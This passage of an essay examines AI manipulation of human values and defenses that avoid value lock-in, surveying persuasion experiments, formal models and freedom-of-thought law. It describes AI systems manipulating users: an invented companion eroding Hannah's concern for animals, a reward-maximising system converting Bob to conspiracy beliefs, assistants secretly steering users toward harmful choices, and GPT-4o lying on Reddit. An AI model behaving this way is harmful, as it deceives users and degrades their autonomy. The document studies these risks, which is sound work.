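# Defenses against AI manipulation of human values that do not lock values in

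## Value manipulation, value lock-in and the tests for a defense

Value manipulation is persuasion that changes what a person cares about by misleading them or exploiting their weaknesses, instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. People have always done this to one another, but a single AI system can hold millions of private conversations at once and tailor each one to the listener. One possible response is to make a society's present values permanent, in its institutions or in the AI systems themselves, before anyone can use such systems to change them. Later generations could then not correct whatever the present one has got wrong. Other defenses try to protect people while leaving their values free to change. They include legal rights over one's own mind, limits on persuasive AI, AI advisors that warn their users of manipulation, and measures that keep a society's shared information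 reliable.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means influencing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An AI system's output counts as manipulation if it (1) is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behavior, beliefs or preferences, (2) does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and (3) is likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instills a false belief. Much manipulation involves no falsehood,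 such as exploiting a friend's guilt to get a favor.

None of these conditions requires anyone to intend the effect, so they can cover AI systems that pick up manipulative habits in training that no developer wanted. The conditions also concern how the influence works, not its results. Honest persuasion can end badly, as in one of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, where good evidence convinces someone to give a child a nutritious meal and the child turns out to have an allergy. In practice, honest persuasion and manipulation are often mixed, which makes them hard for any law or software to separate. A fitness coach, for example, may cite solid research on exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

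In an invented case, Hannah gave up meat at nineteen and sends money every month to a group that campaigns against battery cages. She begins talking to an AI companion most evenings. It never argues with her about animals, but it is a little warmer on the evenings when she doesn't mention them, jokes about the earnest people she volunteers with, and tells her more than once that she has carried enough guilt for one person. Eight months later, she has canceled the donation and animal welfare bores her.

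The companion could have targeted a decision, a belief or a value, and these differ in how they can be repaired. If it had talked Hannah into ordering chicken one Friday, she could have regretted it on Saturday. If it had convinced her that caged hens feel no pain, a veterinary study could have corrected her. But if she still knows that the hens suffer and no longer minds, no missing fact will bring her concern back. The Hannah of eight months ago has the strongest complaint but is no longer around to make it, and the present Hannah will sincerely report that she feels better.

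Long conversations are well suited to this kind of change. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a chatbot can adjust its approach to each reply and shift someone in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews most of what it writes. Beth Barnes's 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion* had already described a companion much like Hannah's, with a persona tailored to one person. After some months, it would sway that person's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, while someone else fully controlled the opinions it promoted. Barnes estimated a 30 percent chance that such a "companion bot" would become feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, but called the number very made-up.

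### Corruption by accident and on purpose

In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai described two problems that most work on AI safety had overlooked. The first is that AI systems that try to help people might unintentionally corrupt those people's values. Machine-learning systems often behave erratically on inputs that are unlike their training data or designed to fool them, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. AI might give people power, or put them in strange situations, faster than their moral development could keep up. It might create pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist. It might also respond to a user's request with moral arguments that are extremely convincing but wrong.

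People can do more than follow their gut reactions. They can reason slowly, notice that a case is unfamiliar and distrust their first response, and explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from the ones in which humans evolved. Dai granted some of this. The remaining worry is that some arguments could be built specifically to defeat slow reasoning. Cults and conspiracy theories suggest that even human persuaders sometimes find such arguments.

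*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives accidental corruption a mathematical form. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward at each step. In the paper's version, the reward comes from a person whose way of evaluating things can change, and the AI system's actions affect that change. In one example, a system can choose whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates such content at −100 at first, and at +100 once the system has converted him. If the system maximizes the total of Bob's ratings, each taken at the moment he gives it, its best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him, because it loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step.

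Even though nobody in the example wants Bob to believe in conspiracies, the incentive arises whenever a developer rewards a system for satisfying someone whose tastes the system can change. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time have roughly this objective.

Dai's other problem is deliberate corruption. In a world where many owners have their own AI systems, each owner has a reason to use them to shift other people's values in a profitable direction, even when the others lose more than the owner gains. Hannah's companion could be an example of either problem. Its developer may have rewarded it for keeping users content, and guilt about hens made her less content. Or a meat producer may have paid for the change in her values. The transcripts could be identical in both cases, so a defense that detects only bad intent would miss the first.

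### The argument for early commitment

Value lock-in means fixing a set of values so firmly in institutions or AI systems that later people cannot change them. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines it more strictly, as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future of Earth-originating life can no longer change at all. Rulers and churches have tried to make their values permanent before, but death, error and new inventions undid their efforts. AI might remove some of those obstacles. *AGI and Lock-in*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that with enough time and effort developers could probably build AI systems that reliably pursue given goals, partly by testing them in many simulated situations. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that once a civilization has invented all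 the major technologies, new inventions would no longer upset its balance of power.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that durable machines alone would make values last. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and still change their values greatly, and that software rots even though it never dies.

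Early commitment is the choice to lock values in now, before AI can distort the choice. The case for it runs:

1. AI systems will soon be able to change people's values on a large scale.
2. Such change is a loss, judged by the values people hold today.
3. No weaker defense will hold.
4. So people should fix their values first.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, so the four lines are reconstructed from writers who mostly fear the conclusion. Barnes predicts that people who worry about manipulation by someone else's AI will try to limit themselves and their children to material that matches their ideology, and warns that this could end in isolated ideological camps or stable authoritarianism. Dai feared that people would ask their AI systems to protect them from "value drift" without being able to tell drift from philosophical progress. MacAskill comes closest to endorsing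 part of the argument. As Hanson quotes it, MacAskill's "lock-in paradox" holds that society must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. This is a much smaller commitment than the full argument requires, and its purpose is to keep moral debate open.

The closest formal analogue is an objective that Carroll and colleagues examine, under which an AI system judges every later outcome by the preferences the person had at the start. Such a system can still have a reason to change someone's preferences, although the objective is appealing because it seems to remove that reason. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, although the life would not make him happy. A system that optimizes for his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he comes to hate it.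 Similarly, if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system records his preferences, its best policy is to maintain those beliefs and convert him again if he recovers. Asking Bob periodically what he wants may not help, because the converted Bob asks for more of the same.

Bob's case exposes a weakness in the informal argument too. Early commitment protects good values only if people commit before any serious manipulation. If Hannah fixed her values at the end of the eight months, she would make her indifference permanent. The conclusion also depends on a claim missing from premises 1 to 3, that fixing values would lose less than leaving them exposed.

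Moral anti-realism, the view that no moral facts hold independently of what people value, can strengthen premise 2. A realist can hope that Hannah or her grandchildren will rediscover the truth about animals. On an anti-realist view, if concern for animals vanished, nothing outside human attitudes would make its absence a mistake or lead anyone back to it, so people who care about animals now have more reason to protect that concern. But anti-realism also makes "corruption" harder to define, because nothing went wrong from the later Hannah's standpoint. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing from an anti-realist position, describes ethics as an especially general form of deciding what to do, with no separate moral facts to describe. On that view, nobody can fault her new values for getting such facts wrong. An anti-realist can still object to how her values changed, and ask whether she would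 have agreed beforehand to months of flattery and mockery as a way of changing her mind.

That last question weakens premise 2 somewhat, because most people's present values include some wish to go on learning. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago. It argues that someone can find that prospect appalling without believing in any inherent essence of goodness. If so, an anti-realist need not count every change of values as a loss, but only changes that come about in ways people reject. Those ways are hard to specify, and the mathematics alone does not identify them. Carroll and colleagues note that the formal structure of Bob's case also fits a different story in which the AI's influence looks welcome.

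### Four tests for a defense

Premise 3 is the one that alternatives to lock-in have to defeat. A defense deserves to count against it to the extent that it does well on four questions:

1. Does it cut manipulation enough?
2. Does it leave room for honest changes of mind?
3. Does it hold as AI improves?
4. Can it avoid becoming a manipulator or a lock-in itself?

"Enough" cannot mean completely, since parents, preachers and advertisers have never met that standard and societies have lived with them. It matters more that researchers measure the right thing. They can learn little about a case like Hannah's from a trial that records one decision at the end of one chat, because her companion influenced her over hundreds of unremarkable evenings.

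Total isolation would protect people very well from manipulation, but it would leave very little room for honest changes of mind. Subtler defenses can fail in the same way. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) shows this with a model of a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Random exploration, neighbors, lessons from a changing environment and the assistant all influence each user's values, V. The assistant keeps a record, M, of what the user has valued so far. At each step, it pulls V toward M by α(M − V), where α is the strength of the assistant's influence, while M moves toward V at a rate λ.

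Suppose Hannah, after long thought and with no companion involved, moves one unit away from her recorded values, and the other three influences are zero. The assistant pulls her back while its record moves slowly toward her, and by the time they meet she has lost α/(α + λ) of the move. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, she keeps a fifth of it. The assistant would also undo four fifths of a change that a manipulator had caused, which is welcome, but it treats the two changes alike because it has no information about why she moved. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that an assistant with a fixed pull toward the past risks locking values in, and they favor one that adapts. They also cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform a person in ways that nobody can judge beforehand. An anchor to present values could keep people from having such experiences.

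Durability is the hardest of the four to establish, because a defense can only be tested against the models that exist at the time. A filter that catches every trick a current chatbot uses may do little against a successor trained to get past it, and Dai suspected that attackers have the easier task. Much of the case for early commitment rests on this doubt. Its supporters can grant that a defense works now and still question whether it will work after several more generations of AI.

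The fourth question arises because a protector needs power over the person or society it protects. An advisor that Hannah trusts to warn her about her companion has the same access to her that the companion had. Barnes doubts that even careful efforts to make AI truthful can avoid locking in existing biases and assumptions. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that could limit a protector. An AI system may act only if every version of the person that could result would rate the system's policy at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives in all, and each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use.

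Hanson makes the same complaint about whole societies. MacAskill wants institutions that would restrain competition between cultures, so that humanity has time to reflect before it settles on a set of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to do this could itself make one set of values dominant, which is the outcome MacAskill fears, and would probably do so sooner than competition would. The objection is weaker against a rule that covers only the means of persuasion and that a later majority can repeal, but it still applies because somebody must decide which means break the rule.

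## How far AI can change people's minds

Premise 1 in the case for early commitment is that AI systems will soon be able to change people's values on a large scale. Most experiments that seem to support this premise measured something narrower, usually opinions about public policy a few minutes after a chat. On that measure, AI systems now outperform the best human persuaders researchers have recruited. Their record outside experiments is much weaker, and only a few studies have looked at values.

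### Contests with human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a persuader, and then rated it again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' final ratings.

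In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models beat every group of human persuaders they were tested against. Before the first experiment, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the best to compete, alongside 132 unselected workers. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The last group was 19 professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

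| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Even the best of the 275 people who competed in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, while the groups of human persuaders converted between 24 and 34 percent.

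In the coaching experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. They learned to make about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but they moved listeners only one point further, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI, which normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. When it had to keep to roughly 50 words and wait about a minute and a half, as the debaters did, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

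The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants chatted with either an AI model or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the sums were tiny and the money came from the researchers. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for Forethought, doubts that the result carries over to real donation decisions.

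### Persuasion by volume

Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the AI was more persuasive than humans because it delivered more information, faster. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Slowing it down lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how understood they felt fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved. After adjustment for the number of claims, there was no longer a reliable difference between AI and human persuaders.

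*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) had found the same pattern a year earlier. The study tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, and compared eight instructions for the model. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, were less effective than the plain request.

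Personalization and larger-scale training, two common fears about AI persuasion, had smaller effects than expected. Tailoring arguments to information about the listener added less than half a point on average, and training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. By contrast, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of their training were 3.5 points apart. Inexpensive methods also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one model to predict which reply would move a listener most and used it to choose from at least a dozen candidates at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o.

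More persuasive AI was also less accurate. When told to use facts, the more persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated which combination of model, training and instructions would be most persuasive, and almost 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. Listeners did not penalize errors either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up.

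Whether this is manipulation depends partly on why making more claims persuades people, which the data do not show. Each extra claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Both would be rational persuasion under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, as long as the claims are true. But people may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A system that exploited this shortcut could be manipulating them without saying anything false.

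Hannah's companion used none of these methods. It gave her no facts about hens and influenced her through warmth, teasing and timing. Personalization had a small effect in a nine-minute political chat, but that is weak evidence about a companion that has listened to someone for eight months. Researchers have thoroughly measured one way of changing minds, but it is probably not the one that matters most for values.

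### Voters and manipulated choices

AI persuasion has also been tested during elections, when many voters already have firm preferences. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments during the 2024 US presidential campaign and the 2025 campaigns in Canada and Poland. Participants were randomly assigned to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. These conversations shifted preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could differ (Nature Asia, 2025). In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that the models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when instructed to stay truthful.

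In those experiments the persuader's side was fairly obvious. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the persuader a hidden aim. Their 233 participants considered imaginary financial choices, such as which product to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants discussed their choices with a neutral assistant, and others with an assistant secretly instructed to steer them toward a harmful option.

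With the manipulative assistant, participants switched to a harmful option in 61 percent of financial cases, compared with 28 percent with the neutral one. (The abstract gives 62 and 36 percent.) In emotional cases, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. A third assistant had the same hidden aim and a list of established psychological tactics, but did no better than the one without the list. Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. These effects are large, and they come closer to manipulation in the strict sense than anything in the political experiments. But each outcome was a single decision about an imaginary situation, the kind of harmful choice that Hannah could regret and reverse the next day.

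### Weak results outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds very little evidence that AI persuasion worked in the 2026 US midterm elections, though campaigns and governments should be getting results with AI systems if these can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 percent of that spending and lost heavily, and polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had been winning people over late in the campaign, the polls should have underestimated the Republicans instead.

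This evidence is weaker than it looks, because elections depend on many things and a party can lose heavily even if its advertisements help. Advertisements also lack the back-and-forth that made the models effective. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation moved opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a written message from the same model.

Some campaigns have used chatbots to text with voters, which is closer to what the experiments tested. In one campaign, according to Tadepalli, 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those kept texting for an hour or more. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of the candidate Chris Taylor. The group behind it told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 10,000 responded, or about 1 percent. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026),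 some people in the political texting business expect AI to be revolutionary for campaigns, while others describe political texts as a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve.

Covert foreign campaigns have struggled as well. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations that use ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such material spreads, and that many operations had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also doubts that hundreds of fake accounts arguing for the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to China changed anyone's mind, but offers this only as anecdotal evidence.

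An unauthorized experiment on Reddit points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Linch reports that its accounts outperformed about 98 percent of human users. GPT-4o also lied freely, in one case posing as a rape victim. Linch regards the experiment as more realistic than a supervised trial, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will not follow research ethics either. But the forum was unusual, since its readers had asked for opposing arguments.

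Linch estimates overall that current AI is between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships, capturing attention and shaping preferences as well as winning arguments. Linch gives more weight to the scarcity of real-world effects than to the experiments, but acknowledges that researchers may not yet have brought out the best that current models can do. The estimate is informal but a fair reading of mixed evidence, because the experiments show that AI systems are better than people at only one part of persuasion, and persuasion mostly involves other skills.

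### The attention bottleneck

A persuader has to get someone's attention before any argument can work. Experimenters pay for the attention of their participants, who have agreed to talk and will read several hundred words at a time on a subject they may not care about. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting attention is the difficult step in real life, and that AI does little to make it easier.

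If a campaign texts 10,000 voters and 1.7 percent reply, 170 people have a conversation with the AI. If each of them moved by 13.9 points, the full effect from the 2026 experiments, the average shift across all 10,000 would be roughly a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, too small for any election poll to detect. The results from the experiments and the midterms are therefore consistent, and a system could be superhuman in conversation while barely affecting an election.

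The same bottleneck limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That saving is useful to a campaign, but much smaller than the almost zero cost of generating text might suggest. Suspicion may also make chatbots less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* links a chatbot's apparent partisanship to weaker persuasion.

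But the bottleneck protects people only from an AI that must first get their attention. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice is already giving it their attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude how to stop a candidate she disliked in the mayoral primary. Claude told her which of his rivals to vote for. In May 2026, though, only 15 percent of respondents to a survey in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Hannah's companion faced no bottleneck, because she went to it most evenings. The weak effect of campaign texts is therefore poor evidence that a companion or an everyday assistant could not influence its users.

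### Moral judgments and value priorities

None of the results above concerns values directly. Someone who turns against a housing policy after reading 37 claims about it may care about the same things as before and have changed only her beliefs about what the policy would do. Experiments on moral judgment come closer to testing whether AI can change people's values.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots. One reasoned from moral duties, on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the other from utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one with the best overall outcome. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, then a week later discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Harming someone would produce a better overall result in half of the dilemmas but not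 in the other half, where it is wrong under both theories. The researchers compared each person's answers across the two halves to score duty-based and utilitarian inclinations separately. Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory and left the other score roughly unchanged.

The change also seemed to extend beyond the dilemmas to political views. In a second study with 274 Americans, the duty-based chatbot again raised duty scores. A statistical analysis linked the higher scores to less support for ten of 11 proposed policies, including abortion freedom, mandatory vaccination and limits on gun ownership, although the chatbot had not argued about policy. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. If the result holds up, a developer could shift political opinion by giving a popular assistant a consistent moral outlook, even if the assistant never mentioned politics.

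*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with a more openly manipulative design. Its 53 participants rated misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the midpoint, and for strictness if it was below. Mild ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and harsh ones fell by about half a point. Participants found this chatbot no more or less convincing than a neutral one, which suggests they had not noticed what it was doing. Their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently.

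One problem with that design is that extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people give them a second time, whatever happens in between, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle. Ratings of the comparison scenarios started close to the middle, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but an experiment that pushed people away from the middle would be more convincing.

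In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30 percent of participants completely reversed their judgment of a moral dilemma after reading an AI's counterarguments. That is a large shift, but people can reverse their judgment of one dilemma without changing what they care about.

Only *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured value priorities themselves, using a standard psychological questionnaire on how much people care about values such as achievement, security, tradition and the welfare of others. Its 200 American participants wrote advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. Although the chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values, participants who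 chatted with them came to rank personal interests, especially success and status, higher relative to social ones. The shift was small to medium (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and in the same direction with all three chatbots.

This looks like a mild case of the accidental influence that Dai worried about. No one asked the chatbots to make people more self-interested, and a filter for persuasion would have found nothing obvious. The difference from the control group had almost vanished by the next task, which participants did without AI.

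### How long the effects last

Value manipulation matters most if the new values persist. The experiments vary widely in how long they followed people and in what they measured.

| Experiment | What it measured | Last follow-up | How much remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Policy opinions | One month | 36 to 42 percent |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference between candidates | More than a month | About a third |
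| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Policy opinions | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Small donations | About 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |
| Sabour and colleagues | Imaginary single decisions | None | Unknown |
| Lyu and colleagues | Inclinations across 20 moral dilemmas | Two weeks | 59 percent (duty) and 74 percent (utilitarian) of the gap between groups |
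| Teng and colleagues | Ratings of misdeeds | 14 to 16 days | No detectable fading |
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | The next task | Almost nothing |

Political opinions mostly drift back within a year. In the 2026 experiments, the human persuaders' effect faded even further than the AI's, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect it. The effects on moral judgment look more durable, but the groups were small and the follow-ups lasted only two weeks. Participants also judged the same dilemmas or misdeeds again, so some may have remembered their earlier verdicts. Effects on value priorities faded fastest of all in the only direct measurement. Longer-lasting change is possible, at least when someone sets out to produce it. Rahman and colleagues mention an older experiment, with no chatbot, in which a 30-minute exercise aimed at people's values had effects that were still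 detectable four weeks later.

All these experiments tested one conversation or a few, whereas a person may have hundreds with an AI companion. Suppose someone has one conversation a day, each pushes her views equally, and the effect of each push fades steadily, with 40 percent left after a month. The combined effect would build up to about 33 times that of a single push. Real effects cannot add up so neatly, because people's views can shift only so far and people tire of hearing the same case. But because repeated pushes can accumulate, fading after one chat is not very reassuring. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a subject for future work.

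### Evidence from long-term users

A few studies have followed people through weeks of chatbot use, but they did not track what participants cared about in the rest of their lives. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Their preferences between an AI and a person for talking about personal matters shifted. That could matter for values indirectly, since people who confide in AI give it more chances to influence them. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed weekly chats for a month and recorded what people thought of the chatbot.

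Researchers can also look for influence in people's everyday conversations with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that risked distorting users' picture of reality, leading them to moral judgments that were not really their own, or leading them to act against their values. The risk to moral judgment typically arose when people asked Claude for moral verdicts and accepted them. In some of the worst cases, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave, without asking what the user wanted from a relationship.

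Severe cases of each kind turned up in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still produce tens of thousands of them daily. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018 percent, but no case of demonstrably distorted value judgments.

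That zero is weak evidence of safety, as Sharma and colleagues say. Their method could recognize such a case only if the user expressed the problem in the same conversation. Hannah would never have done so, because once her values had changed, she was content with the result. A single transcript also cannot show a change that builds up over eight months.

Users seemed to like these conversations. In feedback they chose to submit, they gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than to the average conversation. Developers train their models on ratings like these. If developers reward whatever users approve of at the time, they recreate the incentive in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, now with evidence that real people approve.

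## Legal rights to cognitive liberty and freedom of thought

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most states, gives everyone a right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. If that right covers what the AI companion did to Hannah, it offers a way to defend people against value manipulation without locking in their values. But courts have hardly ever applied it, and most recent laws on mental privacy cover brain data, not conversations.

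### An absolute right

States may limit most rights for a good enough reason, such as restricting speech to protect public safety. Freedom of thought is absolute, so states may not limit it for any reason. O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *The right to freedom of thought*, trace this to the wording of Article 18 of the Covenant, which allows limits only on how people manifest a religion or belief. Another article prevents states from suspending the right even in a public emergency. René Cassin, who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, argued that without unconditional protection, states could erode inner freedom indirectly by making people profess beliefs they did not hold.

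The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre compares the right to the bans on torture and slavery, which also allow no balancing against other interests. In CIGI's *Freedom of Thought* (2024), a report for a Canadian think tank, Alegre and Aaron Shull find three protections in it, following the legal scholar Ben Vermeulen:

1. People may keep their thoughts private.
2. Nobody may manipulate their thoughts.
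3. Nobody may punish them for their thoughts alone.

Hannah needs the second. It allows honest changes of mind because it concerns how people come to their values, not which values they end up with. Article 18 also protects people who change their religion, so locking in values by controlling what later generations could think would probably violate it.

The right to freedom of thought has had little practical effect so far. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report to the UN General Assembly, notes that more than 100 national constitutions recognize the right. Yet the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the Covenant, had considered it in at most one case, and the European Court of Human Rights had also avoided it. O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest that lawyers may have treated the right as a symbol, since nobody could observe a violation inside someone's head, or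 assumed that privacy and free expression already protected the same interests. One sign of change came in 2019, when, according to CIGI, Spain's Constitutional Court found the Spanish version of the right relevant to a case about political parties that profiled voters.

### From drug laws to brain scanners

Cognitive liberty is a newer idea, a proposed right to control one's own mental processes. Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire, who founded the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics in California in 2000, invoked it mainly against governments. They held that people have a right to refuse changes to their minds and to make such changes themselves, so they opposed forced psychiatric medication and saw drug laws as limits on the states of mind an adult may choose.

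Later scholars applied cognitive liberty to devices that read or stimulate the brain. Jan-Christoph Bublitz analyzed it as a legal concept in 2013, and in 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno argued that such devices might require changes to the existing rights to privacy and bodily integrity. Nita Farahany's book *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) presented cognitive liberty to a wider public as a right that combines mental privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) describes the current version as including freedom from manipulation without consent.

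That definition would cover a manipulative chatbot, but the scholars who developed it were writing mostly about neurotechnology. The lawmakers who took it up under the name "neurorights" had the same focus, so their laws deal mainly with headsets and implants.

### Where influence becomes a violation

Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, made the first attempt within the UN to set out in full what freedom of thought covers. He found that international law does not define "thought", which leaves it unclear whether the right protects values. Farahany told his consultation that thoughts have "rich" or "substantive" content, unlike emotions, inclinations and preferences. On that definition, a chatbot that changed what a user cares about, but not their beliefs, might not affect their thoughts. Other experts told Shaheed that emotions are an integral part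 of thinking, and O'Callaghan and colleagues mention a definition that includes wishing and desiring. Only a broad definition lets the right protect values, but it also gives absolute protection to parts of the mind that friends and advertisers influence every day.

Shaheed describes three ways of altering thoughts that might violate the right. Coercion works through force or threats. Modification changes the brain directly, for example with drugs or electrical stimulation, without the person's free and informed consent. Manipulation works through the person's own psychological processes, and it is the hardest of the three to separate from ordinary life. The Covenant's drafters agreed that its ban on coercion did not extend to moral or intellectual persuasion. For the cases in between, Shaheed proposes that courts consider four factors:

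- **Consent:** whether the person freely agreed to the practice and understood it.
- **Concealment:** whether a reasonable person would have noticed the intended influence.
- **Power:** whether the influencer had much more power than the person and used it to promote one view to the exclusion of others.
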